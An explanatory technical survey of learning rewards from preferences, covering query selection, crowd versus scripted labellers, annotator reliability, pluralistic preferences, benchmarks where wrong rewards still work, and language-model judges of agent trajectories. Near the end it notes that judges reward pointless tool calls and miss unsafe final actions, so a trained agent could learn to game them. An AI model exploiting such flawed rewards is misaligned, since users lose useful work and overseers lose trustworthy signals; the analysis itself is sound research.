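A thousand clips form 499,500 possible pairs, and nobody can label more than a small fraction of them. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) points out that each answer gives at most one bit of information. Many answers give far less. If every plausible reward function predicts that people will prefer the clip in which the door opens, asking them provides almost no information about the reward.

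The usual remedy is to train several reward models, typically three, from different random starting weights. For each candidate pair, every model computes the probability that an annotator would prefer the first clip. Annotators then rank the pairs on which these probabilities vary most. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs this way, as did Metcalf and colleagues.

Information gain is a more refined rule. It takes the uncertainty of the averaged prediction and subtracts the average uncertainty of the individual models, both measured in bits:

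gain = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Suppose there are two models. If they predict 0.9 and 0.1, the gain is 0.53 bits. If both predict 0.5, it is zero, because both expect the answer to be a coin toss and the label can't favour either of them. The rule also separates cases that disagreement treats alike. Predictions of 0.3 and 0.7 are as far apart as predictions of 0.6 and 1.0, but the gains are 0.12 and 0.24 bits. In the second case one model is certain of the answer, so a surprise would count heavily against it.

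Both rules need a varied set of reward models, and training many large networks takes a lot of computation. Zhou and Biyik track uncertainty along a few directions in one network's weights and update it after each label with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. They can then draw as many reward models as they like without training each one. On benchmark control tasks, their method needed no more labels than four established methods and ran much faster.

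### When informative pairs are no use to the policy

Choosing pairs by disagreement has often worked little better than choosing them at random. Hu and colleagues attribute this to what they call query-policy misalignment. Suppose the door robot has learned to grip the handle and is now practising the turn. Its reward models may disagree most about old clips in which the arm waves at the ceiling, since few labels cover them. Labelling such a pair makes the reward model more accurate overall but doesn't improve the policy, because the arm no longer moves that way.

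They demonstrated this with an agent that moves across a square towards a goal. Most of the segments chosen by disagreement, and many of those drawn at random from the whole history, fell outside the region that the current policy visited. The agent learned faster when they drew pairs only from recent behaviour.

In their main experiments, they drew pairs at random from roughly the ten latest trajectories, using a single reward model and no measure of disagreement. They also tried drawing 20 or 50 percent of the pairs from the full history, in case older clips contained good behaviour that the current policy had missed, but performance fell. Methods that collect fresh behaviour for every policy update don't have this problem, because their candidate pairs are already recent.

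Recent pairs correct the reward model only where the policy currently goes. If the policy later drifts somewhere the reward is wrong, the new behaviour will appear in recent clips and annotators can rank it lower, but only while labelling continues. In some of these experiments, progress stalled once labelling stopped.

The other reason is that a program supplied all the labels. Two clips from nearly the same policy tend to look alike. A program that reads the true reward can rank them however small the difference, but a person may not see any. A compromise is to look for pairs that are both recent and informative. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) describes one such method, DUO, which weighs informativeness, variety and closeness to the current policy.

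### Fifty votes on every pair

Most research on reward learning replaces people with scripted labellers. Metcalf and colleagues tested whether this accurately represents learning from people. They used Walker, a simulated two-legged body, in standing, walking and running tasks. For each task, they trained one policy on the benchmark's own reward, one on scripted labels computed from that reward, and one on labels from a crowd.

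Training lasted 500,000 steps and included ten rounds of labelling, 20,000 steps apart, the last at step 190,000. In each round the crowd received 200 pairs, and 50 people voted on each. Only 100 labels per round went into training. The surplus made up for pairs that most people couldn't judge, at most 27 in any round, and let the researchers repeat the training on ten random subsets. Altogether, 2,033 people in 46 countries cast about 280,000 votes.

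The table gives each policy's return as a share of the return, at the same stage, of the policy trained on the benchmark reward. The first two rows come from a separate test in which policies trained for 20,000 steps using only first-round labels.

| Stage and labeller | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round only, people | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| First round only, scripted | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
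| Steps 0–190,000, people | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Steps 0–190,000, scripted | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Steps 190,000–500,000, people | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Steps 190,000–500,000, scripted | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The first round is the cleanest comparison, because both labellers judged the same clips. Human labels gave better results on all three tasks, even though the majority label matched the scripted one on only 71 percent of pairs for standing, 75 percent for walking and 58 percent for running. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to ties. Early clips show a body flailing on the floor, and people often judged two of them equal. The scripted labeller never recorded a tie, so it ranked such clips by tiny differences in reward, which the reward model then had to learn as if they mattered. The scores are relative, and even the policy trained with the benchmark reward had barely begun to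 learn after so little training, so a score of 0.87 does not mean that the robot could nearly walk.

Policies trained on human labels and on scripted labels scored almost the same until the last round of labelling. After that, the policies trained on human labels fell behind, especially at standing. Neither labeller provided new labels after step 190,000, so the later scores measure how well each finished reward function kept working over another 310,000 steps of training. The comparison also favours the scripted labeller, because the same reward produced its labels and scored the policies.

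Metcalf and colleagues show an example of "walking" learned from the crowd's labels that is in fact a run, with both feet off the ground in one frame. Walk policies trained on human labels still earned 80 percent of the benchmark policy's return in the late stage, so the benchmark's reward apparently did little to discourage running. An instruction that one foot must always touch the ground might have enforced the ordinary meaning of "walking".

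It is less clear why the crowd's reward held up worse. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people struggle to tell good behaviour from slightly better behaviour as the policy improves. But agreement among the voters rose over the ten rounds, which the researchers interpret elsewhere in the paper as a sign that the judgements were getting easier. People may have become more consistent in applying a standard that differed from the benchmark's, which would reconcile the two interpretations. This explanation would fit the results for standing, which ended with the most high-agreement pairs and the widest gap in performance, but the experiment can't confirm it.

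Filtering for agreement did not help either. Using first-round labels, the researchers trained policies on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, on 100 random pairs, and on the 100 with the lowest:

| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

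Only 173 pairs were usable, so 27 of them appear in both the high-agreement and low-agreement sets. The low-agreement labels did worst, as expected. The high-agreement labels did clearly worse than randomly chosen ones on standing and walking, and their lead on running was within the noise. This is probably because people agree most when one clip is obviously better, and a reward model needs few such pairs. Wu's experiments with reversed labels are consistent with this, since close pairs contributed disproportionately to learning there.

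### From agreement to accuracy

Outside a simulator there is no true reward to check labels against, but one can measure how often two annotators agree. Suppose each is right with probability p, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If two annotators agree on 82 percent of pairs, each is right on 90 percent. Agreement of 70 percent implies accuracy of 82 percent, and agreement of 60 percent implies 72 percent.

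Many studies instead report kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 0 for the agreement expected from random answers and 1 for perfect agreement. With two equally common answers, kappa equals 2a − 1, where a is the rate of agreement, and the accuracy of a single vote is (1 + √kappa)/2. Across all tasks, Metcalf and colleagues found a kappa of about 0.1 in the first round and 0.45 in the last. These values would imply that a single vote was right 66 percent of the time at first and 84 percent at the end, but the conversion is rough because participants had four answers to choose from.

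If single votes in the first round were right 66 percent of the time, with independent errors, the majority of 50 would be right on almost 99 percent of pairs. The majority matched the scripted label on 58 to 75 percent of pairs. Some of the shortfall comes from ties, which can't match because the scripted labeller never records one. The rest suggests that the calculation's assumptions don't hold.

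Pairs differ in difficulty, which always makes the formula overestimate annotators' accuracy. If annotators are always right on half the pairs and guess on the other half, they agree on 75 percent of pairs. The formula then gives an accuracy of 85 percent, but the true figure is 75 percent.

Shared biases do more damage than independent errors, because annotators agree more often as a shared bias gets stronger. Suppose that in a fifth of the door pairs a slow arm opens the door while a fast arm misses the handle, and that every annotator picks the fast arm. On the remaining pairs, each annotator is right 95 percent of the time. Any two annotators then agree on about 92 percent of all pairs, which would imply an accuracy of 96 percent if their errors were independent, but each is right on only 76 percent.

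The formula also has a second solution, with a minus sign before the square root. Two annotators would agree 82 percent of the time if each were right 90 percent of the time, but also if each were right 10 percent of the time, for example because the instruction led both to answer the opposite question. Telling these cases apart requires some pairs with a known answer, such as the crash into the guardrail, because no measure of agreement can do it.

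### What people judge by

The Bradley-Terry model, as reward learning normally uses it, assumes that people compare the total reward in each clip. They might instead compare how well the agent acted given where it started. Dandekar and colleagues set out this alternative, the regret model of Knox and colleagues, in which the reward of each step gives way to the advantage of the action:

advantage = (return from taking this action, then acting perfectly) − (return from acting perfectly throughout)

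The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any other.

Suppose clip A starts with the door open. The arm collects a reward of 1 per step for five steps but knocks the door so that it begins to swing shut, which reduces future reward by 3. Clip B starts across the room. The arm heads straight for the handle and has received no reward when the clip ends. The total rewards are 5 and 0, so a person who sums rewards prefers A with 99 percent probability. The advantages are −3 and 0, so a person who judges by regret prefers A with 5 percent probability.

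Training can still work when labels are based on regret. A reward model fitted to them in the usual way tends towards the advantage plus a constant. Over a whole trajectory, the advantages add up to the true return minus a term that depends only on the starting state, so the same policy remains the best. The constant causes problems only if episodes can end early, because a positive constant then rewards the agent for prolonging them. The advantage also depends on what the robot and its surroundings allow, so the learned function may not work with a different arm or a heavier door.

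Dandekar and colleagues argue that people judging a clip don't assume the agent will behave perfectly after it ends. For example, taking a short road along a cliff is a good choice only if the car will steer perfectly. In their model, a person computes the advantage from what they believe the agent will do next. In their view, the ideal belief describes what the agent will be able to do after training.

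An experiment tested whether people's beliefs about the simulated car affect their rankings. One group saw a video of the car obeying traffic laws and overtaking safely, a second saw it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. The analysis covered 46 people per group and used only the answers they gave with extreme confidence.

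People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen the safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person is picked at random from each group, the probability that the one who saw the crashes is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the probability of the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The study therefore shows that pushing people's beliefs in opposite directions can shift their preferences, but it does not show that ordinary annotators' beliefs do much harm.

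A separate simulation tested how an annotator's wrong belief about the agent affects the learned policy. The agent crossed a grid with a goal and two cliff squares and could take random steps, while a simulated annotator ranked its paths based on an assumed rate of random steps. When the agent never took random steps, an annotator who knew this produced a policy with an average return of 7.9, compared with 3.5 for an annotator who expected them half the time. When the agent did take random steps half the time, the correct belief scored −7.4, while a belief in perfect control scored −8.5 because it led the policy to walk close to the cliffs. But with 10 percent random steps, assuming perfect control worked better than the correct belief, scoring 3.1 against 1.5.

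Researchers can easily tell annotators about limits that a clip doesn't show, such as a car's wide turning circle, or have them watch the latest version of the policy before each round of labelling.

People may reward length or flattery when they compare written answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues' comparisons only partly support this concern, since people on the whole slightly disliked the exaggerated answers. But reward models amplified even modest leanings in their training labels, so a mild preference among annotators can matter.

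### Annotators who are careless or reversed

If one annotator in four answers at random, or misreads the scale and always picks the worse clip, the simplest defence is to have everyone label the same pairs and take the majority answer. Erskine and colleagues trace a better defence to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene, which estimates the right answers and each annotator's error rate together. The method starts from a guess at the answers, measures how often each annotator disagrees with them, re-estimates the answers with more weight on the accurate annotators, and repeats.

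Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, apply the idea to reward learning without needing any two people to label the same pair. Each annotator has a trust value t that multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(annotator prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t (R(A) − R(B))))

For a reward gap of 1, an annotator with trust value t = 1 prefers the better clip 73 percent of the time, one with t = 0 guesses, and one with t = −1 prefers it only 27 percent of the time. Training fits the trust values along with the reward model. A value near zero gives the annotator's labels little influence, and a negative value reverses them, so consistently wrong answers become useful.

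The formula has the same ambiguity as the agreement calculation. Reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the labels fit a reward function and its opposite equally well. The method, called TTP, resolves this by starting with a reward of zero everywhere and equal trust in everyone. The first update then follows the majority, and later ones raise the trust placed in whoever agrees with it.

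In tests with ten simulated annotators, covering every mixture of reliable, random and reversed ones, TTP found the reward's correct orientation about 99 percent of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones. When they didn't, it tended to learn the opposite reward. Starting from large random rewards instead of zero cut the success rate to 57 percent even with a reliable majority, because annotators who agreed with the random start gained trust first.

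The researchers then trained simulated robots with three reliable annotators and one reversed. On a task in which an arm sweeps an object into a hole, TTP succeeded in about 85 percent of attempts, while standard training on the same labels stayed near zero. The best competing method, which filters out suspicious labels one at a time, reached about half of TTP's rate. For a walking robot limited to 500 comparisons, adding a reversed annotator helped more than adding a random one. With two reliable and two random annotators, a reversed fifth gave a return of 533, and a random fifth gave 263. When an annotator reversed only some answers, at random, TTP assigned that annotator little trust and didn't invert the answers.

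Real annotators are seldom wrong on purpose every time, though a mislabelled button would have the same effect. Shared bias is a more common danger, and TTP doesn't protect against it. If most annotators favour a fast-moving arm, TTP follows the majority and places less trust in the few who watch the handle.

### When annotators want different things

Two people can rank the same pair differently without either making a mistake, for example if one wants a door opened quickly and the other wants it opened gently. If 60 percent of annotators prefer the quick clip and 40 percent the gentle one, a single reward function fitted to their rankings gives the quick clip a reward ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher. The same gap would result if every annotator found the clips nearly equal. A policy trained on this reward opens the door quickly, against the preference of the other 40 percent.

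Showing people the same pair again some days later can help to separate mistakes from disagreement, because people tend to repeat a preference but not a mistake. When someone disagrees with other annotators on many pairs, the cause is also more likely to be taste than carelessness.

Training a separate reward function for each person would account for these differences, but few people supply enough labels to train one. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, also point out that some products, such as powered exoskeletons, need safety validation for every policy. Their method, PREC, sorts users into a fixed number of groups and trains one reward function per group. It assigns each user to the group whose reward function best explains their labels, refits the reward functions, and repeats both steps. Each group's training also gives a small weight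 to users outside the group, so that a group with few members doesn't overfit.

PREC asks users to label single clips good or bad instead of ranking pairs, though the grouping step would work with either. Kim and colleagues report that, in simulated locomotion tasks with few and noisy labels, PREC's policies served users better on three measures of overall welfare than either one shared policy or separate policies for each user. The person deploying the robot has to choose the number of groups, and a minority smaller than the smallest group will still be outvoted.

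### Experts, crowds and users

Whether an expert labels better than a crowd depends on why the crowd makes mistakes. If its errors are independent, voting can make up for a lack of skill. For example, five people who are each right 70 percent of the time reach the right majority on 84 percent of pairs. If they lack the knowledge to judge, as with a subtle error in a medical answer, adding more people will only increase agreement on the wrong answer. The accuracy of the crowd workers who ranked Atari recordings for Brown and colleagues varied widely from game to game, so the same sort of crowd can be good or mediocre even within one kind of task.

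Five votes on one pair also cost as much as one vote on each of five pairs. When errors are random, spending the money on more pairs is often better. Under the bound of Chowdhury and colleagues, 1,000 pairs with five votes each, at 84 percent accuracy, are equivalent to about 450 perfect labels, while 5,000 pairs with one vote each, at 70 percent accuracy, are equivalent to 800. Repeated votes are still needed on a sample of pairs to measure agreement and recognise ties.

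For language models, the person who asked the question is sometimes the best judge of the answer. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) considers the labels that chatbots collect by occasionally showing a user two answers and asking which is better. Users know what they meant and often know the subject, but they have no reason to choose carefully. The company can't insert questions with known answers or ask for the same comparison twice, because the user decides what to ask.

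Their solution is to take the two answers from models of unequal strength. Suppose attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer 70 percent of the time. A user who clicks at random will choose it 50 percent of the time. In general,

P(user picks the stronger model) = 0.5 + attentiveness × (0.7 − 0.5)

so a user who picks it 60 percent of the time has an attentiveness of 0.5. The system estimates this value for each user and keeps only the labels of attentive ones. It needs a fair amount of history, because over 40 choices the share that a random clicker gives the stronger model typically varies by about 8 percentage points either way. The 70 percent has to come from elsewhere, such as a few dozen comparisons by experts. Otherwise a careful user of two similar models looks the same as a careless user of two very different ones.

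Cai and Li found that the filtered labels improved the models they trained. But their main analysis assumes that the stronger model wins equally often for every user. Someone who consistently prefers the weaker model's short, plain answers would look inattentive, and the filter would discard their real preferences as noise. Where this assumption fails, they suggest grouping users or taking the subject of the question into account.

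## Ranking pairs by recorded scores or a judging model

Asking people about every new pair is slow, so researchers often have a program rank the pairs instead. If the recordings include a reward for each step, the program can compare the total rewards. If they don't, a language model or a vision-language model can compare the two behaviours. Both methods produce labels quickly and consistently, but a flaw in the score or the model can cause the same error in many pairs.

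### Adding up the logged reward

Many offline datasets come from simulators, which log the reward at every step. Turning such a log into ranked pairs takes four steps:

1. Draw two segments with the same number of steps.
2. Add up the logged reward in each.
3. Record a tie if the two sums differ by less than a threshold.
4. Otherwise, rank the segment with the higher sum first.

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) uses segments of 25 steps and records a tie if their summed scores differ by less than 12.5, an average of half a point per step. Sums of 100 and 92 are therefore a tie, while 100 ranks above 80.

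A fixed threshold suits only one scale of reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, tie the threshold to the agent's performance:

threshold = 0.1 × (segment length / episode length) × average return of the current policy

Two segments count as equal if their total rewards differ by less than a tenth of what the policy earns on average in a segment. With segments of 50 steps, episodes of 1,000 steps and an average return of 200 per episode, the threshold is 1. When the average return rises to 800, the threshold is 4.

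A short segment narrows down which steps account for the label, but it leaves out what those steps led to. Lee and colleagues use segments of 50 steps for walking robots and 25 for robot arms.

A segment of any length can have a high total score and still end in a bad state. Suppose one Hopper lunges forward, earns 3 per step for 25 steps, and falls just after the segment ends. Another hops steadily, earns 2 per step over the same 25 steps, and keeps going for 500 more. The totals are 75 and 50, so the lunge ranks higher. A reward model trained on many such pairs learns to reward lunging.

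Labels based on regret avoid this problem. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, write the regret-based score of a segment as the sum of the advantages of its actions. If the outcome of each action is certain and later rewards are not discounted, most terms cancel and leave

sum of advantages = sum of rewards + V(last state) − V(first state)

where V is the most reward the agent could still collect from a state. If both Hoppers start in the same state, V(first state) cancels in the comparison. The lunge scores 75 + 0, and the steady hop scores at least 50 + 1,000.

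Nobody knows V exactly, but the dataset usually contains what happened next. Adding the logged reward of the following 100 steps gives 75 for the lunge and 250 for the steady hop. This estimate of V depends on the policy that made the recording, so a promising state still gets a low estimate if that policy performed poorly from there.

Labels based on recorded scores cannot reflect anything the log did not measure, however the segments are chosen. Lin and Brown point out that a driving reward may depend only on reaching the destination and omit safety margins. Labels from that log would rank a reckless drive that arrives above a careful one that stops just short.

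### Scripted labellers with deliberate flaws

A scripted labeller that is always right is too easy a test for a method, so Lee and colleagues built several flawed ones. Their starting point is a Bradley-Terry formula with two extra settings:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (S(A) − S(B))))

S = sum over steps t of γ^(H − t) × reward at step t

H is the number of steps in the segment. A higher β makes the choices follow the scores more closely, and a γ below 1 gives early steps less weight. Each labeller differs from the perfect one in a single respect:

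| Labeller | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | β infinite, γ = 1 | Always picks the higher sum |
| Random | β = 1 | Wrong 27 percent of the time at a gap of 1, under 1 percent at a gap of 5 |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | The last 10 of 50 steps carry 65 percent of the weight |
| Mistaken | 10 percent of labels flipped | Wrong equally often on close and clear pairs |
| Skipping | No label if both sums are below the threshold | Drops pairs in which neither segment shows much success |
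| Tie-giving | Tie if the sums differ by less than the threshold | Does not force a choice between near-equals |

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tie-giving labellers, and often did poorly with the random and mistaken ones. Lee and colleagues chart the short-sighted labeller's results but don't comment on them. Short-sightedness probably matters less for a steady gait, where the last ten steps resemble the rest, than for a task with a decisive moment early in the segment.

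On Quadruped, a four-legged robot and one of the harder tasks, skipping pairs and declaring ties worked better than perfect labels. Ties probably help because the reward model doesn't have to fit trivial differences, which is also how Metcalf and colleagues explained the crowd's early lead. In another test on Quadruped, choosing pairs by the reward model's uncertainty produced more ties than choosing them at random, yet the agents earned higher returns, so a query can be useful even when it ends in a tie.

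Lee and colleagues tried to counter the mistaken labeller's errors on Walker by softening the labels, training towards 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, but with 500 labels the gain was marginal. *RIME* (2024), a method designed for noisy preferences, uses the same family of flawed labellers.

Most of these flaws are errors in reading the true reward. None of the labellers ranks behaviours by a goal other than the designer's, and only the short-sighted one favours a particular feature of behaviour. A method that handles all of them may still fail with annotators who prefer fast movement.

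### The same reward makes the labels and the score

In most of these experiments, the same reward function labels the pairs and scores the trained policy. If the function omits something people care about, neither the labels nor the score will reflect it. Suppose the reward for the door robot counts only how far the door opens. The scripted labeller then never ranks a segment lower for scraping the paint, and a policy that scrapes it can still get full marks.

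A high score shows that the method recovered a known function from comparisons, which is useful for comparing methods given the same labels. It is much weaker evidence that the method can learn from people. Metcalf and colleagues' comparison of crowd labels with scripted ones had the same bias.

### Benchmarks on which a wrong reward works

Good results can also mislead in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent trains only on recorded behaviour. In a typical test, researchers hide the logged reward, learn a replacement from ranked pairs, and train a policy on the replacement. A policy that does well doesn't prove that the learned reward is good, because the policy might have done equally well with no useful reward.

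Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, checked this on 17 datasets from the widely used D4RL collection. They replaced every reward with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and retrained the policy. The table gives results for advantage-weighted regression, which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to more reward than expected. "Half-trained" and "expert" describe the policy that made the recordings.

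| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah, half-trained | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| HalfCheetah, random actions | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Medium-sized maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |
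| Merging traffic | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 |

On the half-trained Hopper data, a constant reward did slightly better than the true one. With a reward of zero, the algorithm gives every recorded action the same weight and so imitates the data, which is enough if the data is good. In the mazes, the recordings show a ball travelling to many places, so imitating them does not take it to the one goal.

In the expert HalfCheetah row, though, the three rewards gave similar results because the algorithm did badly with all of them. Even with the true reward, the policy scored only 468, far less than the policy trained on recordings of a half-trained agent.

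Shin and colleagues kept the five datasets on which trivial rewards reduced performance by at least 20 percent by their measure: both mazes, merging traffic, HalfCheetah with random actions, and one of three kitchen datasets. The kitchen dataset is the least convincing choice, because its rounded score is 0.3 with either the true reward or zero reward.

Their own results show how much the dataset matters. They learned rewards from pairs ranked by true return, and scored the resulting policies on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward. The learned reward reached 94 on half-trained Hopper and 86 on the medium-sized maze. On the same scale, the constant reward works out at 104 on Hopper and −16 in the maze. The maze score is therefore better evidence that the policy learned something from the rankings, even though it is lower than the Hopper score.

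### Why a negated reward can keep a robot upright

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, went further and trained on rewards that were zero, random, or the negative of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on locomotion and robot-arm datasets. On many of these datasets, a wrong reward still produced a good policy. Some Hopper agents trained on wrong rewards did better than those trained on the true reward.

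Li and colleagues attribute this to both the algorithms and the data. Offline algorithms cannot test actions that the data does not cover, so many of them are pessimistic and give a low value to anything that leads outside the data. The policy therefore stays in recorded situations for as long as it can, which Li and colleagues call a survival instinct. In the Hopper data, a recording stops when the robot falls, so the long recordings are the ones in which it hopped well.

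Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so the lowest possible total is −100. With a negated reward, hopping forward earns −0.5 per step, for a total of −50. The data contains nothing after a fall, so a fully pessimistic algorithm assigns −100 to what follows. Staying upright therefore still scores higher than falling, even though every hop is penalised.

This depends on how the dataset represents a fall. Li and colleagues removed the end-of-episode steps from the Hopper and Walker data before training on wrong rewards. If the data had shown the episode ending at a fall, the total reward from then on would have been 0, and the negated reward would have favoured falling at once.

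They suggest measuring how much help a dataset gives in this way:

estimated bias = J* / (J* − J_worst)

J* is the best achievable return, and J_worst is the lowest true return among policies trained on the three wrong rewards. If J* is 100, the bias is 10 when the worst policy earns 90 and 1.25 when it earns 20. The bias counts as infinite if the worst policy matches or exceeds J*, as happened on the expert data for Hopper and Walker with one of the more pessimistic algorithms.

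### Which datasets do test a reward

Li and colleagues found that the reward mattered more when the recordings came from many different policies, as in the replay datasets for Hopper and Walker, because there are then several ways to stay within the data and only some of them are good. The reward also mattered on HalfCheetah, where every recording lasts 1,000 steps, so length doesn't indicate how good the behaviour was. Wrong rewards there mostly did no better than imitation, and on the mixture of half-trained and expert recordings, performance fell as the reward moved further from the true one.

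Shin and colleagues' results don't fully agree. On Hopper's replay data, their policy scored 1,127 with a constant reward and 1,046 with the true one. Shin and colleagues used a different algorithm and only three random seeds, so a list of suitable datasets is not enough. In each study, researchers need to train their own algorithm on zero, random and negated rewards and report those scores next to the score for the learned reward. The constant-reward agents served the same purpose for D-REX on Atari.

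For this reason, Choi and colleagues built new datasets, using tasks from Meta-world (a set of robot-arm simulations) and elsewhere, and checked them with those three wrong rewards. But changing the tasks does not solve the problem by itself, since Li and colleagues found that wrong rewards often worked on Meta-world too. Their recordings ended at success or after 500 steps, which again gave the successes an advantage.

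Researchers still use D4RL. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) evaluates a method on its locomotion, kitchen and robotic-hand datasets, with up to 40 percent of the non-tied labels flipped. It also reports the correlation between the learned and true rewards, which the survival instinct cannot inflate because measuring it doesn't involve a policy.

A stricter test is to teach behaviour that the data hardly contains. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random attempts at CartPole, in which a cart carries a hinged pole, and trained a policy on preferences for keeping the pole upright. The pole was balanced and in view for 23 of 200 steps in the data, and for 111 under the trained policy. In an open maze, a policy trained on preferences moved a ball in anticlockwise circles, although no recorded segment showed a complete circle. Training on rankings from six volunteers later produced the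 same behaviour, so the result does not depend on a scripted labeller.

### Having a model compare the behaviours

Most behaviour outside simulators has no logged reward. A judging model can still rank it automatically by comparing two behaviours and picking one, whether they are written answers, robot videos or the work of software agents. Vision-language models such as GVL, which Tian and colleagues tested on robot videos, can also rank a pair of videos by scoring each one.

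Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, used language models to label 1,171 pairs of trajectories in which an agent works through a user's request with software tools. The trajectories contain 2 to 64 turns. Some pairs test planning, and others test recovery from errors, refusal of unsafe requests, or the decision not to use a tool.

The prompt gives the judge the list of tools, the user's messages and the full trajectory. It also defines the failures that matter and describes each score from 1 to 5. For planning, a trajectory gets a 1 if the agent attributes a fact to a tool that never returned it, and a 4 if the work is correct apart from one or two redundant calls. The judge also has to mark specific errors and give a short reason, which makes its scores easier to check.

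The labelling procedure has five steps:

1. Three judges score each trajectory separately, and the median becomes its score.
2. A further review takes place if the scores differ by 2 or more, if the judges disagree about a critical error, or if candidates tie. The researchers discard cases that remain unclear.
3. They pair a high-scoring trajectory with a lower-scoring one.
4. A judge compares the two directly, and the pair stays only if the result matches the scores.
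5. Two people rank a sample of the pairs.

Scores of 5, 4 and 2, for example, have a median of 4 but trigger a review. Three votes help most if the judges make different mistakes. The paper lists only two models for this work, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, so at least two of the three votes presumably came from the same model.

Scoring behaviours one at a time also takes fewer requests than comparing every pair. A hundred behaviours form 4,950 pairs but need only 100 scores from each judge. For a judge that can only compare behaviours, Choi and colleagues' method inserts each new one into a ranked list by binary search, which sorts 100 behaviours with at most 573 comparisons. The method assumes that preferences are transitive, and a mistake early in a search can put a behaviour in the wrong half of the list and mislabel dozens of pairs.

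### What a kappa of 0.71 to 0.86 measures

Two people independently ranked 291 of Wang and colleagues' pairs, and a third settled their disagreements. The paper reports the first two people's agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.71 for planning and 0.86 for refusals, the highest value. If both answers are equally common, the two people agreed on about 86 percent of planning pairs and 93 percent of refusal pairs. With 80 planning pairs and 51 refusal pairs, the difference could be due to chance.

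The figures show that people who follow the written criteria usually reach the same verdict, so the task is well defined. Kappa alone does not establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the labels are reliable, because it measures the two people's agreement with each other, not with the models. If the two people agree on 68 of 80 pairs, their kappa is 0.70 whether the models' labels match all 68 of those verdicts or none.

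The share of pairs on which the model's label matches the verdict people settled on is missing. A sample of 80 pairs would estimate it to within about 7 percentage points if the true share is 90 percent. That estimate would apply only to pairs that passed the filters, which removed the most ambiguous cases. The people also used the same kind of criteria as the models, so an omission in the criteria would affect both.

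### Order, length, effort and style

Wang and colleagues then tested other models against these labels. The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. GPT-5 was right on 85 percent of the refusals but only 46 percent of the harder multi-turn planning tasks. The benchmark deliberately includes near-misses, so accuracy on ordinary pairs may be higher. But the scores measure agreement with labels from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. This has the same problem as scripted labellers, because a judge that shares an error in the labels is marked correct.

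A judge may favour whichever behaviour it sees first. Suppose it judges 60 percent of pairs correctly in either order and picks the first behaviour on the rest. Its accuracy is 100 percent if the better behaviour always comes first and 60 percent if it always comes second. Wang and colleagues present each pair in both orders and average the results, which gives 80 percent here. For training labels, it is better to drop a pair whose verdict changes with the order, or send it to a person.

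A judge may treat a longer answer as a better one, so Wang and colleagues tried to match the lengths within pairs. They mostly succeeded, but among the refusals, the preferred trajectories averaged 1,219 tokens (short pieces of text) and the rejected ones 2,233, so a judge that simply favours shorter answers could do well there. Long inputs are also harder to judge. Above 32,000 tokens, several of the tested models did worse than guessing, and judges that read both trajectories at once declined most sharply.

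Judges also rewarded visible effort. They preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that answered directly, and gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged. Some overlooked an unsafe final action after a long series of helpful turns, much as a Hopper's total reward can be high even when its lunge ends in a fall. Because these errors are systematic, an agent trained on such labels could learn to make pointless calls.

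A judge may also rate text more highly when it resembles its own. To limit this, Wang and colleagues used different models to produce the trajectories and to label them. The separation is incomplete, because GPT-5 edited some trajectories and the closely related GPT-5.1 served as a judge. Qwen-Plus, the most accurate of the tested judges, had also produced some of the trajectories, and the benchmark does not measure whether this raised its accuracy.

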